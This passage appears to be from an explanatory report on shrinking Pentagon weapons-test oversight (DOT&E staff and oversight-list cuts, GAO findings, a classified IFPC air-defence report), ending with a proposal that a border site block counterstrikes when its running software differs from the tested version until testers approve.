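DOT&E, the office that would check this, has shrunk. It had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Several factors shortened the list, and the armed services still test programmes that leave it. But GAO found that the staff cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", according to Breaking Defense's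 *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

Outsiders can't judge how much this matters for a particular air defence, because the detailed results are often secret. DOT&E issued a classified report in April 2025 on a demonstration of IFPC, a new Army air-defence launcher. Publicly, DOT&E says only that IFPC needs more testing before the Army decides on full production in early 2027.

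The border site can at least enforce its own retesting. If the running software doesn't match the tested version, the site should keep intercepting but block every counterstrike until testers approve the change.
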